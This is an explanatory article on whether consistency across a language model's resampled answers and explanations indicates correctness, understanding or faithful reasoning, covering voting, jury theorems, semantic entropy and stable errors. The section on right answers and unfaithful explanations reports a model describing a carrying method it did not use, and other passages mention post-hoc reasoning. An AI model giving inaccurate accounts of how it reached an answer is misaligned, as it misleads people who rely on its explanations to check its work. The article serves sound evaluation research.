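# Consistency of a Model's Explanations Across Repeated Samples as Evidence of Understanding

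## What is compared, and what it might show

A large language model is a program that continues text, writing its reply to a prompt one small piece at a time. If it is asked the same question twenty times, it will usually write twenty different replies. All or most of the final answers may agree, whether or not the reasons given for them do. Checking for agreement is easy and requires no independent record of the correct answers. Its main appeal is that people can therefore use it on questions that nobody at hand can mark. However, "the model is consistent" can refer to several different comparisons, and people draw several different conclusions from it.

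A resample is another answer from the same model to the same prompt that differs only because of random sampling. A paraphrase is a rewording of the question that should leave the correct answer unchanged. An explanation is the set of reasons a model writes for its answer, whether before or after the answer itself.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, explains how a model chooses each token. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a routine called the decoder draws one token at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the model repeats the process for the next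 one.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a single step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model's scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. About one run in three will therefore continue with "ball" or "car" instead of "cat".

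Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these odds. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. The chance of "cat" rises to about 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.50 at 2. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that the decoder takes the most likely token every time as the temperature approaches zero, and that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. A model at temperature zero will repeat itself almost perfectly whether it is right or wrong, so a stability figure means little without the temperature used.

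If a different token is drawn early in a reply, everything after it can change. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations twenty tokens long. Two long explanations will therefore hardly ever match word for word, so a useful comparison has to look at what they claim. Hydari and Iqbal add that the systems serving a commercial model can shift the probabilities slightly before any token is drawn, for instance through the way they group requests from different users, and that the user usually can't prevent this. As a result, real resamples can differ slightly more than they would from sampling alone.

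### Reasons before the answer, reasons after it

A model can explain its answer before or after giving it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the term predict-then-explain for the arrangement in which the model answers first, then writes an explanation given both the question and the answer. In explain-then-predict, the model writes the explanation first and uses it to reach the answer. Step-by-step reasoning that precedes an answer is called a chain of thought.

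*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses a whiteboard analogy to illustrate why it matters whether an explanation comes before or after the answer. A person is solving a problem in a room where their memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval they can read the board and add one word, so they write down intermediate results, because nothing else survives the reset. A language model is in a similar position, since only the text so far carries information from one step to the next. Written reasoning can therefore change the answer only if it comes first, as in a chain of thought.

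Written reasoning seems to affect a model's answers in at least some cases. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, took three successive training stages of one small open model, had each write out its working for addition problems, and then swapped the working among them. Working from the final stage gave higher accuracy than working from the earlier ones, whichever stage received it. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, put survey questions about affordable housing to three open models. Asking for a brief rationale before the choice gave a different response from direct answering in 20.6 to 35.3 percent of matched comparisons. Some of these differences are probably sampling noise, since each run was an independent draw, and opinions about housing have no correct answers to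 score the choices against.

However, reasons written before the answer may not have produced it. Sometimes the answer is already settled before the chain of thought begins, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a pre-committed answer. Even when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, as Levy and colleagues point out, the steps may omit calculations done between one word and the next, and a reader may take them to mean something different from what they mean for the model.

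### Five answers to one question

A baker bakes 12 trays of 15 rolls and sells 60. How many rolls are left? Here are five invented samples of one model's response to this question.

| Sample | Written reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 15 = 180 rolls. 180 − 60 = 120. | 120 |
| B | The baker made 180 rolls, because 15 × 12 = 180. Taking away the 60 sold leaves 120. | 120 |
| C | Total baked: 12 × 15 = 180. Sold: 60. Left: 180 − 60 = 120. | 120 |
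| D | 60 rolls fill 4 trays. 12 − 4 = 8 trays. 8 × 15 = 120. | 120 |
| E | 12 × 15 = 170 rolls. The baker sold 50. 170 − 50 = 120. | 120 |

Answer agreement, often called self-consistency in the literature, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Here it is 100 percent. Explanation stability is the degree to which the reasons in different samples make the same claims, whatever their wording. A crude score for it is the share of sample pairs whose reasoning matches. Five samples make ten pairs, and only the three pairs among A, B and C match, so the score is 0.3.

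Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a more refined measure of the same type. They take the samples that share the most common answer, break each explanation into separate claims, and average the distance between pairs of explanations, with credit for partial overlap. They keep this number separate from the agreement of the answers because unanimous answers can come with contradictory explanations. The paper presents a design and has no experimental results so far, but the distinction between agreement in answers and agreement in explanations doesn't depend on results.

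Sample D is a good solution and sample E is faulty, yet each lowers the crude score by the same amount. Replacing either one with another copy of A's reasoning raises stability from 0.3 to 0.6, even though replacing D leaves the faulty sample in the set. Five copies of E would score a perfect 1.0. A low score may therefore point to a fault, or it may only mean that the problem has more than one solution and the model can find them. A pupil who could solve the baker's problem both by rolls and by trays would, if anything, seem to understand it better than a pupil who could solve it only one way.

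The harmless kind of variety also occurs in real outputs. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes a case in which every sampled response to a question about repeated minus signs counted the negations correctly and reached the right answer. The responses presented the argument differently, one of them by analogy with a simpler case, but their arithmetic was equivalent.

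The opposite mismatch also occurs, where the reasons stay stable but the answers change. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined questions on which a model gave opposite answers under two versions of the prompt. The reasoning in these pairs was 96 percent as similar as the reasoning in pairs whose answers agreed. In one pair, both chains of thought listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer, then diverged at the end. Among the models tested, only GPT-4o's reasoning changed appreciably when its answer did.

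### Right answers and valid reasoning

Sample E shows that a correct answer does not guarantee valid reasoning. Reasoning is valid here if each step follows from the question and the steps before it. Both right and wrong answers can have valid or invalid reasoning, so there are four possible combinations.

| Answer | Reasoning | In the baker's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | 180 − 60 = 120, and the model answers 120 |
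| Right | Invalid | 170 − 50 = 120, and the model answers 120 |
| Wrong | Valid | 180 − 60 = 120, but the model miscopies the result and answers 102 |
| Wrong | Invalid | 170 − 60 = 110, and the model answers 110 |

A marker who sees only the answers cannot tell the top two rows apart, or the bottom two. A right answer from invalid reasoning, or from a guess, is a lucky answer; Shukla and colleagues call the invalid-reasoning version a silent failure. In their example, a trader buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The reasoning computes 55 − 40 = 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment", and arrives at the correct profit of $15. Reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck tends to fail on a related question. For example, if the question were how many rolls the baker made in the first place, the reasoning in sample E would give 170.

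Wrong answers with valid reasoning can be common under certain conditions. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put an open model, Qwen3-32B, under adversarial pressure until it abandoned a correct answer. On two sets of test questions, the written reasoning was still correct in about half of the cases where the answer first switched. Someone who read only the final line would have missed that the reasoning contained the right answer.

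### Three things stability might indicate

If a model gives the same answer with the same reasons every time, one might conclude that the answer is correct, that the model understands the matter, or that the explanation is faithful. Understanding here means the ability to answer correctly, for sound reasons, across the range of questions that depend on the same idea. An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. These conclusions need different evidence, because each can be true while another is false.

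A system can give correct answers without understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, describe two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations, while EQUATION computes ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION 76 percent, because the table reflects air resistance and the formula ignores it. LOOK-UP would also be perfectly stable, returning the same entry on every repetition, but it can't answer for a time that is not in its table.

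A model can also answer correctly and give an unfaithful explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and gives the right answer, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but have to develop their own ways of doing it. If so, the carrying explanation should be very stable across samples because the model learned it from textbooks.

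Finally, an explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a simple program converts Fahrenheit to Celsius by subtracting 30 and halving the result, and prints this rule beside each answer. The rule describes exactly what the program does, but the program gives the boiling point of water as 91°C every time. A wrong answer that a model repeats in all or nearly all samples is a stable error, and resampling alone does not reveal it.

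### Testing understanding with questions and explanations

The definition of understanding above draws heavily on *Understanding Understanding* by Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), who wanted a test that would apply equally to people and machines. They define a domain as a set of questions, a probability distribution over them, a set of possible answers that includes "I don't know", and a score between 0 and 1 for each answer to each question. If a question belongs to the domain, so do its natural rephrasings. An agent understands the domain if its average score reaches a passing grade, say 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer, one that scores zero, is negligible, say below 0.001. It can still make occasional ordinary mistakes. The working definition here adds that the agent's reasons must be sound, so that a run of lucky answers doesn't qualify.

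Nobody can ask every question in an interesting domain, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate how much a random sample can establish. If an agent averages 0.9 on 100 questions, its true average is above 0.81 with 95 percent confidence; with 10,000 questions, that lower bound rises to 0.89. Ridiculous answers are harder to rule out. Finding none in 1,000 questions shows only that their rate is below about 0.3 percent, and finding none in 10,000 lowers that bound to 0.03 percent. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's rule of thumb is to use 1,000 questions to estimate the average and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. At $10 for a person to judge each answer, the larger test costs $100,000.

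This arithmetic shows a limit of resampling. Resampling the baker's problem a thousand times measures how reliably the model handles that one question, but it does not test the rest of the domain.

If an agent explains its answer by stating a procedure that also applies to many other questions, an examiner can give credit for those questions without asking them. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a domain that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the agent has stated a sound procedure for multiplication, the examiner can use all the remaining questions for literature. Each literature question is then about as informative as four questions from the mixed domain for estimating the average score, and about as informative as two for bounding the ridiculous answers.

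The saving depends on their two stated assumptions, that the agent really used the procedure it claims and that it would apply that procedure reliably to every question it covers. The first is faithfulness and the second is a form of general competence. Stable explanations are weak evidence of competence, since a model that describes the same procedure twenty times for one set of numbers may still slip on the next set, and they are almost no evidence of faithfulness. Faithfulness matters even to someone who cares only about performance. In the example of 36 plus 59, an examiner who believes that the model carried the 1 is judging it by a procedure it did not use, and the procedure it did use may fail on different sums.

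The stated procedure also has to be definite, such as a piece of code or an equation. Leyton-Brown and Shoham report a 2023 exchange in which they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A and ended before B did. They then asked whether B or C started first, which the premises don't determine. ChatGPT restated the premises as a list and concluded that B came first. When reminded that events have duration, it produced much the same list and concluded that C came first. An examiner couldn't use an explanation like that to predict ChatGPT's answer to any other question.

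Philosophers dispute whether any amount of question-answering could settle whether a model understands. Leyton-Brown and Shoham side with the pragmatists, who hold that a concept has no content beyond its observable consequences. John Searle takes the opposing side with his Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book but understands none of them. Chen and colleagues distinguish ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in the right performance, from model-based accounts, on which performance is only evidence of the right internal structure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided. For a person who wants to catch errors, ability matters most, though examining the system's internals may give reason to expect that ability to extend to questions nobody has asked.

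### Two measures

Studies of consistency usually test whether some score, such as answer agreement, is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 1.0 and 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0.9 and 0.4, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

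Rank correlation, often Spearman's, applies when both quantities vary by degree, such as explanation stability and an expert's grade. It measures how similarly the two quantities rank the same items. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and a value near 0 means that knowing one ranking helps little in predicting the other.

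## Probability theory: when agreement is evidence of truth

For a given prompt and settings, a model has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer, and resampling estimates those probabilities. If a model gives an answer 70 percent of the time, that answer's share of 20 samples will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and its share of 2,000 samples by about 1. More samples give a more precise estimate of how the model tends to answer, but they can't establish whether it tends to answer correctly.

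### What a vote converges on

The French mathematician Condorcet proved the classic theorem about voting and truth in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and every juror has the same chance, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), compares the jurors to repeated tosses of a coin biased toward the truth.

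Taking the majority answer makes a model less accurate when each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right on each independent sample, the majority of 11 samples is right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 percent. If the chance is 0.3, the majority of 11 is right only about 8 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 almost never, so a user would do better to draw one sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this effect backfire and reports it on most of the hard science problems tested with small models.

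With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's single most likely answer. On each question, the vote's accuracy therefore tends to 1 if that answer is correct and to 0 if it isn't. Over a test, it tends to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct.

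The number of samples this takes depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that the vote misses the most likely answer with probability at most (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), where m is the number of possible answers, K the number of samples and γ the margin. With two possible answers and a margin of 0.5, 24 samples are enough to find the most likely answer with 95 percent probability. If the margin is 0.1, the number given by the formula rises to about 600.

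A user cannot tell from any of this which answers to trust. A model that answers A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time produces the same samples whether A or B is true. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* found that agreement among a few samples could not even identify the problems on which voting would help.

### Errors that scatter and errors that gather

People use voting because they expect errors to scatter, so that wrong answers split their votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that a model that is right 30 percent of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. Suppose the other 70 percent is divided equally among seven wrong answers. The correct answer then has probability 0.3 and each wrong answer has 0.1, so a vote over 100 samples selects the correct answer more than 99 percent of the time. If a single wrong answer has probability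 0.4 instead, the vote converges on that answer as samples are added. The guide's claim that accuracy always improves with more samples is therefore too strong.

In practice, voting can help a great deal when the wrong answers are scattered. Bay and Yearick analyzed a log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, had answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single sample was right about 27 percent of the time, while the vote was right on 45 percent of the problems. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but in different ways. The vote stopped improving after about 64 samples. On another 43 percent of the problems, the correct answer appeared among the 256 samples but did not win the vote.

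The premise that wrong answers scatter while correct ones agree fails most obviously when there are only two options, since all errors are then the same answer. It also fails when errors have a common source. Slips in a long multiplication can produce many different numbers, but people who misremember the capital of Australia mostly say Sydney. Correct answers can also scatter. If a program counts "two hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers, it splits the votes for the correct one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that with unclear matching or correlated samples, extra votes can produce a confident shared error.

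### Luck and misconception in numbers

A made-up model that answers four-option questions shows what resampling can filter out. On 80 percent of questions, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.95. On 10 percent, it has a misconception and gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.95. In both cases, the other three options share the remaining 0.05 equally. On the last 10 percent, it guesses uniformly at random.

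A single sample is right with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.017 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 79 percent. The model repeats a favorite answer in all five samples with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774. Questions with five matching samples therefore include known answers, at 0.8 × 0.774 = 0.619 of all questions, and misconceptions, at 0.1 × 0.774 = 0.077. Five guesses match with probability 4 × 0.25⁵, about 0.004, so guesses add only 0.0004. Accuracy on the questions where all five samples agree is 0.619 divided by 0.697, or about 89 percent.

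The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

| Samples, all agreeing | Share of questions | Accuracy on those questions | Likelihood ratio of the latest sample |
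|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 78.7% | – |
| 2 | 83.8% | 86.9% | 1.80 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 88.4% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 69.7% | 88.9% | 1.01 |
| 20 | 32.3% | 88.9% | 1.00 |

The second sample exposes most of the guesses. By the fifth, more than 99 percent of the remaining errors are misconceptions, which repetition cannot remove because the model repeats them as reliably as the answers it knows well. It has eight well-known answers for every misconception, so accuracy can never exceed 8/9. Requiring 20 matching samples instead of 5 rejects more than half of the accepted questions and barely improves accuracy.

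If the model instead knew 60 percent of the answers and had misconceptions about 30 percent, the ceiling would be two thirds. Resampling alone can't distinguish that model from the better one, because both give a favorite answer on 90 percent of questions and guess on the rest, so their samples show the same pattern of agreement. Someone has to check some of the answers against an answer key to learn how many of the favorites are wrong.

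### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem with witnesses in place of samples. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that several unreliable witnesses can together establish a story that none of them could establish alone. As Olsson (2003) recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis reasoned that a witness could tell very many false stories, so independent witnesses would hardly ever happen to tell the same one. The best explanation of their agreement is therefore that the story is true.

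Agreement between independent reports can greatly raise the probability that they are true. Suppose one of 100 suspects committed a burglary, and each witness names the culprit with probability 0.1 and otherwise names one of the 99 innocent suspects at random. A witness names any particular innocent suspect with a probability of only about 0.009, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 11. One report raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 1 percent to 10 percent. A second independent report naming the same person raises it to 55 percent, and a third to 93 percent.

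Agreement among witnesses is evidence of truth under two conditions. Each witness must be credible enough that their report alone raises the probability of the claim. The witnesses must also be conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report gives no further information about what another will report. The likelihood ratios of their reports then multiply.

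Under the standard definitions of independence and credibility, agreement among independent witnesses can't support a claim if each report is worthless by itself. Olsson proved this in 2002. If the witnesses name suspects completely at random, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying these ratios together still gives 1. Laurence BonJour had argued in 1985 that Lewis asked for too much, and that agreement could establish a claim even in this case. Michael Huemer, who published an earlier version of Olsson's argument, later rejected the standard definitions and showed that under weaker ones agreement can support a claim, though they don't guarantee that it will.

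A related debate concerns how to measure agreement. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), like Olsson, represent testimony as an ordered list, so that five reports of one claim are distinct from a single report. Shogenji's 1999 measure gives n reports of a claim with prior probability P a score of 1/P^(n−1). Five witnesses who pick the same person out of 100 equally likely suspects score 100 million, while five who pick the same one of two score 16. This matches the intuition that agreement on something specific is more striking. However, the score depends only on the claim's prior probability and the number of reports, so five witnesses who all heard the same rumor score the same as five who saw the burglary. A detailed explanation that a model repeats in every sample also scores high, but the repetitions could still come from one source.

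### How independent are a model's samples?

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) comes closest to describing the situation of a resampled model. The jurors don't influence each other, but they all see the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors reduces the effect of mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct the evidence itself, so as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

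Dietrich and List use a simple case to show why such jurors are not conditionally independent. If you knew the defendant was guilty and learned that ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If the jurors were conditionally independent, the first ten votes would not change what you expect from the eleventh.

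In a resampled model, the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, take the place of the shared evidence, and the samples are independent given both. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the mathematics problems and found a correlation of only about 0.0007 between runs once the problem was fixed. But across the whole set of problems, the correctness of two samples of the same problem had a correlation of about 0.4, because some problems suited the model and others didn't. A user who is wondering whether an answer is true doesn't know which kind of problem it is, so the independence of the random draws on a fixed problem isn't the independence needed to trust a unanimous vote.

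In the made-up example, the correct odds in favor of the shared answer are 8 to 1, but wrongly treating the five matching answers as independent would put the odds at about 55,000 to 1. That calculation assumes each answer is right 79 percent of the time and otherwise chosen at random from three wrong options, which gives each answer a likelihood ratio of about 11.

Paraphrasing a question changes the prompt but not the model's weights. It can expose an answer that depends on the particular wording, so agreement across paraphrases may be stronger evidence than agreement across resamples of the same prompt. Measuring how much stronger requires counts from questions with known answers. Paraphrasing won't expose a misconception that the model holds under every wording.

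Separate models have different weights, so in principle their answers are closer to independent than repeated samples from one model. Suppose a second model has the same mix of knowledge, misconceptions and guesses as the made-up one, but its misconceptions are unrelated to the first model's. If each model gives five matching answers and the two models agree, the answer is right about 99.5 percent of the time. If the models share half of their misconceptions, this falls to about 93 percent. If they share all their strengths and weaknesses, the second model adds no evidence and the figure stays at 89 percent.

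Real models seem to share many of their errors. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement on nine models used as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n voters with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine judges were equivalent to about two. Different developers may train on much of the same text, which would give their models some of the same misconceptions.

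### Confidence and consistency in people

The psychologist Asher Koriat has found a similar pattern in people. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that someone facing a two-option question draws a handful of considerations from memory, perhaps seven, and chooses the option that most of them favor. Their confidence reflects how strongly the considerations agree. If 70 percent of the considerations a person could draw favor one option, someone who draws seven will choose that option about 87 percent of the time. In this model, confidence is a sign that the person would give the same answer again. In one experiment, people who answered general-knowledge questions twice repeated 95 percent of their more confident answers and 74 percent of their less confident ones.

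Confidence also usually correlates with accuracy, which Koriat explains by proposing that most considerations people remember point to the correct answer. To test this, Koriat included questions that mislead most people. The rank correlation between a person's confidence and their correctness averaged +0.47 on questions that most participants answered correctly. It averaged −0.24 on questions that most got wrong, so people tended to be more confident on those questions when they were wrong.

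The same reversal appears within individuals, which is the closer parallel to resampling. Koriat had participants judge which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger, five times for each pair. Participants were more confident when they gave their usual answer for a pair, so on pairs they usually misjudged, they were more confident when wrong.

In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) brought together 16 experiments on general knowledge, perception, memory and predictions of other people's choices, and found the reversal in all of them. A further experiment gave 120 students 62 questions that most of them got right and 62 that most got wrong. Confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.600 on the questions most got right, 0.432 on those most got wrong and 0.516 on the whole set, barely better than chance. The same confidence ratings predicted whether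 an answer was the popular one with an AUROC of 0.591 on the whole set.

On questions drawn at random from their subject, where people were right about 79 percent of the time, confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.674. These results concern human confidence ratings, and a language model may not draw on considerations in the way Koriat describes. But for models too, how well consistency predicts truth depends on the choice of questions. A test made up mostly of questions that a model tends to get right can make agreement look like a reliable guide, and the same score may mislead a user who asks questions on which a mistaken belief is widespread.

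## Asking the same question many times

Researchers first resampled models to get better answers, and later to decide which answers to trust. Resampling works well for improving answers, but how well it shows which ones to trust varies widely with the model and the questions.

### Voting on the answer

In 2022, language models usually answered reasoning problems by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so produces a single chain of thought. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted the model to reason before answering, sampled up to 40 responses at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and returned the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

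Wang and colleagues give the example of a 60-mile bike trip on which Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and ask how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two of its samples reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both 20 and 15 from 60, the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones.

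On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, and that of code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, from 60.1 to 78.0. LaMDA-137B rose from 17.1 to 27.7 percent, but the smallest model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1 to 7.3. When UL2-20B had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four possible flips, it was right half the time with or without voting, which is no better than guessing.

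The vote counts each sample's final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. When PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, one sample compared populations of 88,000 and 95,000 and correctly answered no. Wang and colleagues point out that neither figure is quite right, but the sample counts as much as one with accurate figures.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reported that accuracy on GSM8K was higher when more of the samples agreed, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. People who use agreement as a measure of confidence are relying on this suggestion.

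### Counting meanings instead of words

A program can easily count votes when the answers are numbers or letters, but before counting free-form answers it has to match those that differ only in wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another random sample might give a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

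The method first draws ten answers to a question. A second language model then checks pairs of answers to see whether each implies the other, given the question, and answers that imply each other go into the same cluster. The last step computes the entropy over the clusters:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that the model's answer falls in cluster c. If a developer doesn't release the model's probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster can be used instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found this version works about as well. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, if each has a different meaning.

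Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct 7B. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Semantic entropy also outperformed the alternatives on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, where the researchers turned each claim into questions and resampled the answers.

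The clustering can cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 gave 1 October 1998 in some samples and only 1998 in another. The method treated these as different meanings and so flagged a correct answer.

A more serious limit is that an error the model repeats consistently has an entropy at or near 0, just like a consistently correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address such errors, for example misconceptions learned from the training data.

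### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are and how well existing methods detect them. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and, where it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. If all 16 answers had the same meaning, they classed the error as self-consistent, called a stable error here. They classed all other errors as inconsistent.

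On SciQ science questions, semantic entropy separated Llama3.1-8B's inconsistent errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.882. For its stable errors, the AUROC was 0.461, slightly worse than chance. Across four models and two question sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for stable ones.

Much of this drop follows from how Tan and colleagues defined stable errors. They selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so a score based on disagreement was bound to miss them. Their results for other detectors are more informative because those detectors weren't used in the selection. One, a probe, is a small neural network trained to recognize errors from a model's internal activations. On the same SciQ questions, its AUROC fell from 0.925 for inconsistent errors to 0.792 for stable ones. The AUROC for another detector, which asks Llama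 whether its own answer is true, fell from 0.763 to 0.625. Stable errors therefore resemble correct answers in ways other than being repeated.

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many stable ones or slightly more, across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. If the number of stable errors holds steady while the total falls, they make up a growing share of the errors a user has to catch.

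*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports a similar pattern in stronger models. Ku tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, asking each question five times. Each model gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 percent of the questions, and voting added less than two percentage points to accuracy. Ku concludes that these models' errors are deterministic and that voting can't correct them.

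That conclusion is too strong, because the models had so few errors left to correct. GPT-5's first sample was wrong on 28 questions, and the vote fixed 18 of them without making any correct answer wrong. For DeepSeek-R1, the vote fixed 9 of 30 errors and introduced 2. So even strong models make some errors consistently and others by chance, and the proportions differ between models.

### How far to trust high agreement

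GPT-5 was unanimous on about 960 of Ku's 1,037 questions, and its majority answer was wrong on only 10 of the full set, so its unanimous answers were right at least 99 percent of the time. Agreement was much less reliable in the largest audit of the question, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026).

Ding analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students had collected for a course from three OpenAI models: gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The students drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Ding measured the rank correlation between how much the answers to a question agreed with each other and whether the majority answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all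 twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but modest, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59.

The largest model had the highest agreement on GPQA and the weakest connection between agreement and correctness:

| Model, on GPQA | Average agreement | Majority answers right | Wrong when agreement is 80% or more | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 0.21 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 82% | 52% | 36% | 0.35 |
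| gpt-4.1-mini, with chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 28% | 0.38 |
| gpt-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 48% | 0.20 |

Accepting only gpt-4.1's high-agreement answers would have given 52 percent accuracy, compared with 48 percent for accepting every answer. For gpt-4.1-mini with a chain of thought, the same rule raised accuracy from 58 to 72 percent. The contrast between gpt-4.1 and GPT-5 on the law test fits the ceiling described in the previous section, because gpt-4.1 made far more stable errors on GPQA.

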